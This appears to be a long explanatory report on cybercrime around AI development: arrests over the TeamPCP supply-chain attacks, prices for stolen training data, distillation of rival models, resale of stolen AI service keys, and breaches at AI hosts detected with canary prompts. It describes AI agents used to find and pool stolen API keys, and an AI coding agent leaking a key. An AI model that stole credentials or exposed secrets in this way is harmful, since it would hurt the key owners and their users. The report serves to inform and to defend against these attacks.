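On 26 August police searched homes in and around Perth, Western Australia, and arrested two men. The Australian Federal Police did not name them, but the Australian broadcaster ABC identified them as Ruben Ian Thomson, 21, and Louis Michael Gaebler, 23. An FBI official at the police press conference called Thomson the group's alleged leader, according to the Australian Federal Police transcript, *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026). The Australian commander said only that police would allege both men were members.

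Thomson faces eight charges, including unauthorised modification of data, supplying and possessing data for use in a computer offence, dealing with proceeds of crime worth $100,000 or more, and refusing to hand over device passwords. Gaebler faces six related charges. Martin (2026), in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*, reported that police allege both were "principal participants" who were paid in cryptocurrency. The maximum sentences total 56 years for Thomson and 26 for Gaebler, but courts often let sentences for several offences run at the same time.

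A magistrate refused Thomson bail, and Gaebler's lawyer reportedly did not ask for it. Both men were to stay in custody until a hearing on 18 September, which the press does not seem to have covered. Mistral's code went back on sale around 22 September. If both men were still in custody then, neither could easily have listed it, so somebody else probably had a copy. Neither man has been convicted in this case.

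At the same time, a federal grand jury in the Northern District of California indicted an Australian man over the TeamPCP attacks, according to the title of a Justice Department release listed in ModernAction's *Australian Man Indicted For "TeamPCP" Cyberattacks On Software Supply Chain* (2026). The man is probably Thomson, given what the FBI said about him.

Australian police estimated that TeamPCP's malicious code had potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations, and that the group had stolen more than 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. They put the cleanup cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars, thousands of times the combined asking price of the Mistral and GitHub files. Most of that cost probably came from replacing credentials and checking systems, which companies have to do whether or not anyone buys their data.

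These figures look like minimums. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the security firm CloudSEK counted more than 2,500 organisations that had secrets collected in the LiteLLM attack alone. Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes from Mercor, more than 13 times the police total for the whole campaign. Lapsus$ may have exaggerated, or police may not have attributed the Mercor theft to TeamPCP. Police may also have counted only the thefts they could already prove.

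The charges do not show whether anyone bought a company's files. Dealing with the proceeds of crime could cover ransom payments or sales of access as well as sales of data. Marshall, the Australian commander, said the group could have sold access to other criminals, but not that it had. Press accounts of what Google saw in the chat mention stolen credentials and a planned attack, but no completed sale of a company's archive.

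Police may have better evidence. Officers seized about 100 terabytes of data from one address and had not finished reviewing it when they announced the arrests. The data could include payment records, messages to buyers, or copies of files that companies do not yet know were stolen. How much police can read may depend on the passwords that Thomson allegedly refused to give them.

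## Who would buy stolen training data: prices and evidence of demand, 2025 and 2026

Nobody has publicly documented an AI developer buying a stolen corporate dataset. The closest thing to evidence of a sale is a TeamPCP member's claim that somebody had offered $95,000 for GitHub's code, but that figure may have been the group's own asking price. Developers spend heavily on the same kinds of material when they can get it lawfully, and those prices give some idea of what stolen files could be worth and how much a developer would save by buying stolen copies.

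### What similar data costs lawfully

The nearest lawful equivalent to a stolen company archive is the archive of a company that has closed. SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups shut down, handled about 100 sales of such archives in a year, at $10,000 to $100,000 each, according to highload.tech's *Data-брокери на руїнах стартапів*. The captioning company cielo24 received "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for 13 years of Slack messages, task tickets, emails and files, according to beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data*. Most sellers probably got close to the minimum, since Futurism's *Whale Fall* put the total for nearly 100 deals at over $1 million. The real total was probably somewhat higher than $1 million, because if cielo24 received $200,000 of that, the other archives would have averaged about $8,000, below the reported minimum.

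Buyers pay more for a task ticket linked to the code change that resolved it, because the pair gives a model both a problem and its solution. Records from finance and medicine are most in demand. TeamPCP's $25,000 price for Mistral's code was well within SimpleClosure's price range, and the $95,000 for GitHub's was just inside it. A working AI developer's code ought to be worth more than what a failed start-up leaves behind, but a lawful buyer also gets a contract and someone to sue if the files turn out to be useless.

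Expert-made material can cost far more. According to bayesiansapien (2026), a blog that summarised a visit by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert to Chinese developers, OpenAI and Anthropic spend $10 million or more on a single environment, a simulated workplace for training a model. That is more than 30 times the $300,000 price that Barber and Denain heard for a replica of Slack, perhaps because the larger figure includes many tasks.

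Vendors also sell "off-the-shelf" datasets to many customers, according to Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*. Another copy costs the vendor almost nothing, and the data loses value as models improve. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* points out that this gives vendors a reason to sell to as many customers as they can before the data goes out of date. A thief with an ageing dataset therefore competes with its lawful owner, who can cut the price sharply and still profit.

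### Chinese developers as paying customers

Chinese AI developers, the buyers people usually have in mind when they expect developers to buy stolen data, are already large lawful customers. Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six biggest spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling companies. This is a rough estimate from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who relied on market estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. It covers all kinds of labelling work, with no separate figure for environments, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Still, the estimate looks plausible, because Chinese developers spend at least $50 million a year with a single vendor, AfterQuery, according to Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026).

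Chinese developers reportedly buy some of the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic because they know those products work. ChinaTalk cites a study in which a model's practice attempts took more than 70 percent of the time in this stage of training, so a faulty environment wastes a lot of computing. A stolen archive could offer the same assurance if its files showed which tasks a leading developer had accepted, though the buyer would have to find those files first.

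Lapsus$ reportedly wanted $1 million for a copy of everything it had taken from Mercor, a small sum beside the company's lawful sales. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Because the company was growing quickly, at least half of that probably came in the second quarter. Chinese customers brought in about 2 percent of second-quarter revenue, according to Townhall, so they probably paid Mercor at least $6 million in those three months.

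Those customers may also have had a better idea of what they were buying. In September, Mercor published a guide describing how it had trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen model on 1,928 expert-prepared tasks. The model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from about 16 to 27 percent, according to EconoTimes. At the usual $200 to $2,000 each, the 1,928 tasks would cost about $390,000 to $3.9 million. The guide does not mention a purchase by Alibaba, but ChinaTalk saw data indicating that Mercor had sold the company software-engineering environments.

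In December 2026 the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI, whose companies compete with Mercor, publicly criticised it for selling training data to Chinese customers, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, confirmed that it had such customers but said they brought in less than 1 percent of its revenue, and denied that Mercor was helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. That share could rise, because Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

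The critics have their own interests. Micro1 recruits the same kinds of experts as Mercor and also buys or licenses business records, according to Chouhan's *From selling his father's shoes on eBay at 12*. Scale had sued Mercor the year before.

None of these sales is theft. A vendor that owns a dataset can generally sell it in China, and virtually no laws govern such dealings, according to Lawfare, which argues for restrictions. It would be different if a vendor sold tasks that a customer had paid to keep exclusive, or passed on a customer's confidential instructions. Some lawsuits against Mercor allege that it trained customers' models on material that may belong to other companies, according to Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*. Mercor called the claims speculative. Know-how is harder to classify, because a vendor that cannot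 resell an exclusive product can still avoid repeating its mistakes when it builds a similar one for a competitor, as ChinaTalk points out.

Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, an American advocacy group that wants to restrict sales of American data to Chinese developers, wrote that "What once had to be stolen can increasingly be purchased." Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety*, a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, described the same trade as cooperation based on cost, quality and efficiency. They disagree about whether the trade should continue, but both describe a way for Chinese developers to get American data without dealing with criminals.

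### Sixteen hours of contractors' pay

Mercor has said that it pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, a figure that dates from 2025 and appears in *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*. At that rate, the $1 million that Lapsus$ reportedly wanted for Mercor's files would cover

$1,000,000 ÷ $1,500,000 × 24 hours = 16 hours

of pay. More recent figures make the price look lower still. Bloomberg put the payments at more than $2 million a day, according to Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’*, which would cut the 16 hours to 12. In the first half of 2026 about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue went to contractors, or nearly $2.3 million a day, so $1 million would have covered less than 11 hours.

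| What was on offer | Price | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One expert-made training task | $200 to $2,000 | Lawful |
| Archive of a closed start-up, through SimpleClosure | $10,000 to $100,000 | Lawful |
| One environment for a leading US developer | $10 million or more | Lawful |
| Mistral's code | $25,000 | Stolen, with a promise to sell to one buyer |
| GitHub's code | $50,000, later $95,000 | Stolen, with a promise to sell to one buyer |
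| Mercor's files | $1 million | Stolen, open to any number of buyers |

Contractors' pay measures what the work cost. A stolen copy may be worth a very different amount, especially since most of the archive was apparently data about people.

### Why the thieves asked so little

The usual discounts on stolen data can explain only part of this. Suppose Mercor's archive contained half a year of finished work, which at $1.5 million a day would have cost about $270 million. An exclusive product can cost up to five times as much as a shared one, so a copy that rivals could also buy might be worth a fifth of that, or $54 million. If there is a 30 percent chance that the seller will cheat, as in the lower tier of the older markets, the figure falls to about $38 million. If half the tasks are also out of date, it falls to about $19 million.

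That is still 19 times Lapsus$'s asking price. These inputs are guesses, and the cost of making data is a poor guide to its sale price, but resale, cheating and ageing together would have to reduce the value much further to explain a price of $1 million.

Doubt about the contents probably explains most of the rest. On the same assumptions, $1 million is a fair price for a buyer who thinks there is about a 1 in 19 chance that the files contain the half-year of work. The samples gave buyers little reason to be more optimistic. Lapsus$ may not have known what it had either. Finding good training examples in four terabytes of mixed files takes time and some knowledge of how developers train models, which extortion groups have little reason to learn.

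Legal risk deters some buyers more than others. A large American developer caught with Mercor's files could face claims from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which can all afford long lawsuits. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in Bartz v. Anthropic, a case about pirated books, suggests how expensive unlawfully copied data can become. A large American developer therefore probably wouldn't buy the files at any price. A developer outside the reach of American courts has less to fear, unless it has American investors or customers. So legal risk may have lowered the price mainly by reducing the number of possible bidders.

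Lapsus$ may also have had fraudsters in mind as buyers. Futurism reported that contractors suing Mercor say the breach could have exposed their Social Security numbers. One study of 2022 listings found an average asking price of $15 per record. At that price, records for the 21,677 people on Indiana's register would bring in about $325,000, and records for the 40,000 people alleged in one class action would bring in $600,000. Bulk buyers would pay less per record, but a seller might still get a good part of its $1 million without selling to an AI developer. The Mistral and GitHub archives were mostly code, which is little use to fraudsters, and the sellers never asked more than $95,000 for either. The lower prices fit the idea that personal data raised Mercor's price, though the difference in size could also explain the gap.

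### Distillation as a substitute

A developer can distil a rival's model without any of the rival's files, and a small project may need only a few thousand answers. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated these with a cheaper OpenAI model to make 10,750 bilingual examples and trained a version of Qwen on them, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A former Alibaba engineer said the appeal was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

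Companies may have distilled models on a far larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had sent its Claude models 16 million prompts through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (QOSHE, *Accused Of Copying U.S. AI, Chinese Founders Mint Billions*, 2026). At 2,000 tokens per answer and $15 per million tokens, the answers would cost $480,000, less than half what Lapsus$ wanted for Mercor's files. The developer could also choose the questions and check the quality of the answers as it went. Distillation may get cheaper still. In October, the security company Xint reported a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move a model's reasoning traces to other models (Townsend, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, 2026).

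Distillation does not replace everything a thief could sell. According to ChinaTalk, it costs much less than reinforcement learning and uses much less computing. But distillation teaches by example, usually at an earlier stage of training, and reinforcement learning still needs tasks and graders. A well-organised collection of stolen graders could therefore be useful even to a company that distils heavily. That usefulness will probably decline too, because a strong model can also help build environments for skills that are no longer new.

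The US government has treated distillation as the more serious problem. In an advisory of 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Straits Times reported that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

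One US official considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Either way, several of the companies most often suggested as buyers of stolen data appear to have a working substitute. Distillation is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competitors. But it has become riskier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions would be "on the table" for companies whose covert distillation amounted to theft.

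Some evidence also suggests a market for data gathered without its owners' consent. Resellers of cheap access to leading models record their customers' requests and sell the logs as training data, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*. The logs have the same quality problem as other stolen data. When researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, tested a service sold as access to Google's Gemini 2.5, it answered 37 percent of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with about 84 percent through Google's own service. The reseller may have been passing requests to a weaker model, in which case anyone who bought its logs would unknowingly have been training on that model's answers.

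### Pirated books

Some AI developers have knowingly used unlawfully copied material. Anna's Archive, a search site for pirated books and papers, wrote in January 2025 that it had given about 30 companies fast access to its collection. Most were Chinese, and some were data brokers that intended to resell the collection. The site has asked for donations in the tens of thousands of dollars for such access. It said most of the American companies that contacted it lost interest once they understood that its work was illegal. The site was campaigning for copyright reform at the time, so it had an interest in making demand look large.

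Other evidence supports part of its account. DeepSeek's 2024 paper on DeepSeek-VL lists e-books from Anna's Archive among the training data. Authors suing Meta said in a court filing that the company had downloaded at least 81.7 terabytes of pirated material through the site. Authors suing Nvidia allege that its managers approved a plan to get fast access to the site's collection even after the site warned them that the collection was illegal.

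These cases make it hard to argue that developers would always refuse stolen data on principle. But a pirated library is much easier to buy than a company's files, and it has advantages that Lapsus$ could not offer with Mercor's archive. Its catalogue lists its contents, and its books keep their training value even if competitors have used them too. The site also has a lasting reputation as a supplier, and a doubtful buyer can download a few hundred books to check them.

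### Would a trailing developer buy?

Kannegieter argues that trailing developers would want the stolen data, mainly because some have allegedly been willing to distil closed models. The use of pirated books also supports this argument, since developers accepted an unlawful source when the material was useful and the risk looked manageable.

Lambert's visit, by contrast, suggests weaker demand. Chinese researchers considered commercially available data relatively poor and often found it better to build data and environments themselves, and ByteDance and Alibaba are big enough to have their own labelling teams. A company disappointed by legitimate vendors is unlikely to trust a criminal, who offers no recourse if the data is bad. This is hard to reconcile with $500 million a year in purchases, unless developers buy what leading American companies have already tested and build the rest.

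Any demand for stolen data is probably strongest for material that no vendor will sell, such as tasks that another developer bought exclusively, their graders, and instructions to raters that reveal what a competitor is trying to fix. A developer trying to catch up can buy ordinary coding tasks legally. If Mercor's archive held any exclusive material, Lapsus$ did not advertise it.

The buyer could also be another data vendor. A small vendor's main cost is paying experts, and it could cut this cost by having someone reword stolen tasks and selling the result as its own off-the-shelf product. Its customers might never find out. According to The Information, individual teams or researchers at some developers sign their own contracts with data start-ups, while OpenAI has a central team. A dataset of doubtful origin may therefore have to satisfy only a few people, who mainly care whether it improves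 the model. No evidence has emerged that any vendor has done this, but it would get around the legal risk that probably deters large developers from buying stolen data directly.

No purchase has been documented, which is fairly good evidence that large developers do not routinely buy stolen data, because their staff change jobs often and lawsuits bring their internal messages into court. Meta's downloads of pirated books came to light through such messages. The lack of documented purchases is much weaker evidence that no small company has made a single purchase, particularly since the prominent listings began only in March 2026. If Washington stopped American vendors from selling training data to China, as Lawfare and Consumer Action for a Strong Economy propose, Chinese developers would lose their easiest lawful source of American data, and some of them might start to consider buying from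 thieves.

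## Autumn 2026: stolen access to AI services and break-ins at their hosts

A stolen login or access key to an AI service has many more possible buyers than a stolen training dataset, because anyone can use it to run the models at the owner's expense. Few people can use a stolen dataset, and no AI developer is known to have bought one. During 2026 researchers described a growing trade in stolen logins and keys on criminal forums. That autumn, thieves also broke into companies that run AI models for others or connect customers to them. At one of these companies, they accessed customers' datasets and partly built models.

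### Why a key can be worth more than a dataset

A stolen key is as quick to test as any other stolen login, and its value is easy to judge from the AI company's official prices. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that AI companies usually bill by the token because a conversation with a model can run to any length and use a great deal of computing.

Google calls the theft of this computing "LLMjacking". One Chinese group cost its victims more than $100,000, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. The security company Sysdig warned that a single attack could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are selling stolen GenAI accounts on the Dark Web*. Thieves earn much less than their victims lose. A thief who resold $46,000 of use at 97 percent off, the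 largest discount Google has found, would earn about $1,400.

A stolen key can also give access to data. Unlike a stolen archive, that data includes whatever the owner adds after the theft, as long as the key still works. A stolen key to Anthropic's programming interface gives access to files uploaded to that workspace but not to the owner's chats with Claude, while a stolen browser session could expose conversations, uploads and projects, according to Help Net Security's *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners*. In November 2025 the security company Wiz examined 50 leading AI companies and found that 65 percent had leaked working keys or other credentials on GitHub. One company's leaked keys gave access to about a thousand private models, according to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*.

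A stolen key, like other stolen logins, loses its value once the owner cancels it, so a thief has good reason to use it or sell it cheaply right away.

### What researchers found on the forums

The best early evidence of demand for stolen AI access comes from a trap set by the security company Permiso, which in 2024 leaked one of its own Amazon cloud keys on GitHub with full logging switched on. Within minutes somebody was using the key to run a sex-chat service, which made more than 75,000 successful requests to AI models over two days, according to Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024). Permiso's Ian Ahl said that subscribers pay the operator, who uses hijacked accounts to avoid paying for the models. Permiso logged the chats but not the payments, though the volume suggests the service had real customers.

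In 2026, Google researchers found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on sale on dark-web markets at up to 97 percent off, according to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), which summarised a Financial Times report. At that discount, the most expensive ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, which cost $200 a month, would cost $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement login if the AI company bans the first account. They could hardly offer that without a steady supply of stolen accounts and some hope of repeat business. Sellers of company archives have not offered any similar guarantee.

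The 97 percent discount is a maximum, and the report doesn't give a typical discount or the number of sales. It is also unclear what buyers receive. The service that CISPA's researchers tested seems to have passed off a weaker model as Gemini.

Bitsight, a security company, followed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Discussion of AI grew 45 percent and mentions of ransomware fell 49 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans*. Bitsight compared AI with ransomware and phishing to check whether the forums had simply become busier. It thinks police takedowns and moves to closed channels explain part of the fall in ransomware talk. The number of mentions also doesn't show how many people bought anything.

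One seller advertised an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen AI keys, so the keys' owners pay for attacks on other people. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 computers, which Bitsight could not verify. A reseller called CloseRouter offered the Chinese model GLM at $0.053 per million input tokens, against an official price of $1.12. That is a discount of about 95 percent, close to Google's maximum. However, GLM's weights are free to download, so CloseRouter could have run the model on rented or hijacked machines without stealing anyone's login.

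Hudson Rock, which tracks infostealers, examined a marketplace that sells the contents of infected computers with an AI-written profile of each owner. Genesis Market had let buyers search by country and type of account, while this marketplace lets them type a request in plain language, such as "citrix access to healthcare provider" (Citrix makes software for working remotely). Prices start at $0.25, and buyers must deposit at least $100 in cryptocurrency. The contents of a front-desk computer at a Canadian eye clinic cost $10, and those of a computer from a defence contractor's household cost $9.

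A plain-language search could find the laptop of someone who works for a data vendor, which would have been hard to pick out on Genesis. Pricing still seems as crude as on Genesis, since the contractor's computer cost no more than the clinic's. One listing offered data from an AI researcher in New Delhi, and the seller claimed it included working session tokens for Claude's API. Hudson Rock could not confirm that claim or identify the type of token.

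Hudson Rock matched several listings to infections in its own database, some less than a day old, so at least some of the stock is real and recent. It did not verify the operator's claim to hold tens of millions of logs, or confirm that anyone had completed a purchase. The profiles are also automated guesses, and the site does not explain how it scores them.

### Thieves who spend the keys themselves

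Some thieves use stolen access themselves instead of selling it. From 3 October to 5 November 2026, attackers used AI agents running on Artex, a free security testing tool, to find poorly protected AI applications and copy the API keys inside. The agents checked each key and added it to a shared pool, which gave them access to the models that ran the search, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. Amazon discovered this when the agents sent requests containing records of their own work to its decoy systems. The records named hundreds of targets, though Amazon cautioned that the agents had not necessarily breached all of them. It linked the attackers to China with moderate confidence, partly because the instructions were in simplified Chinese.

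Another campaign took more than 50,000 keys and other credentials from over 400 organisations. Cimpanu (2026), in *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs*, wrote that the attacker targeted logins to AI services, databases and code repositories. The security company CloudSEK found the total in the attacker's logs, which covered only ten days.

Such thieves can avoid most of the searching by breaking into a company that stores many customers' keys to AI services. OpenCode makes a free AI agent for programmers and runs a service called Console, which stores a team's keys to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and uses them on the members' behalf. On 17 October 2026 it confirmed that somebody had broken in the night before. It said 1.4 percent of Console users were affected, and that all of those affected had linked outside AI providers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach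 Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*.

On social media, OpenCode called the breach "related to a large-scale distillation attack". Its email to affected users instead described "unauthorized access to a legacy system" that it was shutting down, and warned that their keys might have been exposed. Both descriptions could be true, but the first is a claim about what the thieves wanted, and OpenCode has published no evidence for it.

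OpenCode's claim that the thieves wanted the keys to generate training data is plausible. Anthropic had already accused Chinese developers of distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts, and keys belonging to paying customers would be harder to spot. But a reseller or a hacker with an automated scanner would want the same keys. The requests the thieves sent could help show which it was. Thousands of varied, difficult problems would suggest distillation, while thousands of role-play chats would suggest resale. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google should have records of how the keys were used, since they bill by use, but none has published their contents.

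### Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI, a US company valued at $17.5 billion in July 2026, runs open-weight models for other businesses, so it has to hold some of its customers' models and data. It suffered two break-ins in October.

In the first break-in, the intruder used an employee's login, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information*. Fireworks at first said that the intruder had reached only the passwords and keys that a limited number of customers had stored for testing models, and that it had found no sign of access to models, datasets or training data. It later corrected this, saying that the intruder had also reached billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and "incomplete models".

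The second break-in began on 23 October at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. By the next day the intruder had reached its development systems and was running unauthorised programs, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. Fireworks stopped the break-in the same day. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* cites a Bloomberg report that the intruder had reached tens of thousands of files, some with customers' data. Fireworks' list of exposed material includes some customers' model weights and datasets.

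Fireworks thinks the attackers wanted money and may have planned to sell access to the models, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers' chats*. The unauthorised programs fit that explanation but don't rule out an interest in the files. Fireworks also has a reason to prefer this explanation, because its customers would worry more about a thief who came for their models. Most of those models were probably adapted from open-weight ones, which anyone can download for free, so their value to a thief would lie in the customer's adjustments and the data behind them.

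Three customers, including Uber and Notion, have described what they lost. Uber is notifying nearly 150,000 drivers that thieves took their personal data, including licence numbers. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, lost transcripts of customers' conversations with its AI. It ended its relationship with Fireworks on 3 November.

The third, Cursor, makes an AI coding tool, and the data stolen from it was the closest to training data. It had given Fireworks a key to a storage area that held records of its coding agent's sessions, mostly from 2025. Such records can show a problem and the steps that solved it, much like the linked task tickets and code changes that buyers of company archives pay extra for. The thief copied the records and found passwords and keys that users had left in the text. The thief used these to get into Cursor's online business tools and old code repositories,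 and on 29 October planted a tampered version of an Anthropic coding extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users received it, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*.

The thief may also have kept the session records to sell or train on, but the only known use of them is the search for passwords and keys.

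### Two million prompts with bait

A break-in at a host usually becomes known only if the host notices it and says so. Dragos, a company that protects industrial computer systems, found a way to detect some break-ins from outside. In November, *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported three breaches of AI hosts, the theft of prompts (the requests that people and programs send to a model), and privacy settings that the hosts had ignored.

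Between July and November, HD Moore's team at Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained canaries, which are unique strings or working decoys planted in data to reveal a leak. Some were web links and passwords, and others were real Amazon cloud keys attached to empty accounts that recorded every attempt to use the keys. Each decoy appeared in only one prompt, so Dragos could trace any use of it to the model, the intermediary and the privacy setting involved, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. The prompts also contained the address of an image on Dragos's server, so any system that fetched the image on the way revealed its address. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred passed through a system it could not identify.

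Strangers used decoys from prompts sent to three hosts, none of which knew of a breach until Dragos told them. The earliest case went back to mid-July. In the largest, thieves took a couple of hundred Amazon keys, each of which Dragos had sent in a single request to one host during a few short periods in late October. Every request in those periods leaked. The thieves tested some keys within hours. They made tens of thousands of requests to Amazon with them, looking for stored files and more passwords and trying to switch on paid AI models. In the other two cases, some of the stolen prompts carried a Zero Data Retention flag, which is supposed to stop a service from storing them.

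A couple of hundred keys out of two million prompts is about 0.01 percent, but that figure doesn't show the risk to an ordinary customer, because nearly all the prompts were sent at other times or to other hosts. Anyone whose request reached the affected host during one of those periods probably had it stolen too.

Dragos's other findings involved no break-in. On an open marketplace for AI computing, some sellers offered the lowest prices, switched on logging and collected the prompts they received. One person on a home connection in France tried to log in with passwords from two prompts, typing them in by hand. A Chinese AI developer, which Dragos did not name, opened the links from more than half the prompts sent to its models between July and October, including about two-thirds of those with a privacy flag. Links in prompts sent to American companies that offered the same models were opened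 too. One link turned up in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent it, and within two minutes people had opened it on six devices in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had shown the developer only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it had a stored copy of the prompt.

The design separates some explanations better than others.

| What Dragos saw | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
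| --- | --- | --- |
| Strangers used keys sent once, to one host | Somebody read those requests | Whether the users stole the keys or got them from the thief |
| Some of the keys came from requests the host had rejected before any model ran | The copying did not depend on a model processing the request | Whether the weak point was the host's own entrance, as Dragos thinks, or a system in front of it |
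| The Chinese developer's software opened links | The prompts reached the developer | Whether it wanted the linked pages for training, security checks or something else |
| People opened a link after 24 days | Somebody had kept the whole prompt | How many other prompts they kept, and why |
| Nobody touched a decoy | Nothing | Whether somebody read the prompt and left the decoy alone |

The keys are stronger evidence than the links, because software may open a link automatically while handling a prompt, but nobody has an innocent reason to log in to a stranger's cloud account. Someone who wanted the prompts only as training data would not need to use the keys or open the links, so the experiment is much better at detecting thieves who want access than thieves who want data. To show that a developer had trained on the prompts, researchers would need to find traces of them in the finished model.

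OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosts, removed three of them on 22 November. It also withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 model listings and denied any breach of its own systems. It did not name the three hosts, but ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identified them as Together AI, Phala and Novita and reported their explanations. Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a key on GitHub, which let an outsider download samples of prompts from June and July. Phala said that an attacker had compromised a server on 21 and 22 October and possibly until 8 November. Novita blamed a configuration error that sent some requests to the Chinese developer MiniMax for more than five months.

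These may not be the same three hosts that Dragos found. Novita described a misdirected request rather than an intruder, so if its account is complete, at least one of the hosts in Dragos's first finding must be another company.

### Access for sale, data taken along the way

The evidence that criminals sell access to AI services is good, though mostly indirect. Researchers have seen advertisements, prices and guarantees, and Permiso watched a chat service run on Permiso's own key, but they have not been able to count the sales. There is no comparable evidence of sales of the datasets and models that thieves reached in the autumn of 2026. The accounts of the Fireworks break-ins do not mention any offer to sell customers' files. The closest thing to a regular trade is still in the logs that resellers of AI access collect and sell as training data.

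By early December, six weeks after the second Fireworks break-in, no one had publicly announced or advertised the stolen files, so the thieves probably did not plan to auction them. By comparison, Lapsus$ announced that it had Mercor's files on the last day of the intrusion, and TeamPCP advertised Mistral's code within three days of its attack. The Fireworks thieves could still have sold the files privately, or thrown them away because they did not know how to value them.

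The thieves' use of the copied data also suggests that they wanted access. Whoever took Cursor's session records and Dragos's prompts searched them for passwords and keys, which can be used the same day. A thief who took the same files to sell as training data would have had to find a developer willing to buy them, and would have left no trace that Dragos could detect.

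## What the law can do about thieves, sellers, buyers and careless holders

American prosecutors can charge a thief with selling a stolen password even if nobody ever uses it. If the thief sells the training data that the password protected, prosecutors usually have to prove more, such as that the data was a trade secret or that the sale was part of a fraud. Legislators wrote most of the applicable laws to deal with bank fraud, industrial espionage or leaked customer records, and training data fits some of these laws much better than others.

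### Thieves and sellers

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, passed in 1986 and amended several times since. It criminalises getting into a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it, with up to five years in prison for a first offence committed for money. Separate clauses cover trading in passwords and demanding money under threat of exposing stolen information, which is how leak sites work. The basic offence is broad because it applies to any "protected computer", a term that covers practically any machine connected to the internet. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Ivan Gennadievich Kondratiev* (2022), an indictment of a Russian accused of using the REvil ransomware, charges him with obtaining information from such a computer.

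The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not cover most insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for money had not broken it, because his job gave him access to the database. An engineer who copies a dataset they are allowed to open is in much the same position. Prosecutors instead use the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 against insiders, and a jury convicted Linwei Ding under it. The maximum prison sentence is ten years for stealing a trade secret and 15 if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government.

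Under the 1996 act, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others do not know it. The prosecution must also prove that the defendant intended someone other than the owner to profit, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed.

Until 2012 the act covered only secrets related to products made for commerce, a gap that would have mattered to AI companies. Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer, copied code from Goldman Sachs' trading system before leaving for a new job. An appeals court overturned his conviction, partly because the bank used the system itself and never meant to sell it. Most training data is similar to that code, since developers sell the use of a model and keep the data it was trained on. Congress then extended the act to secrets related to any product or service used in commerce.

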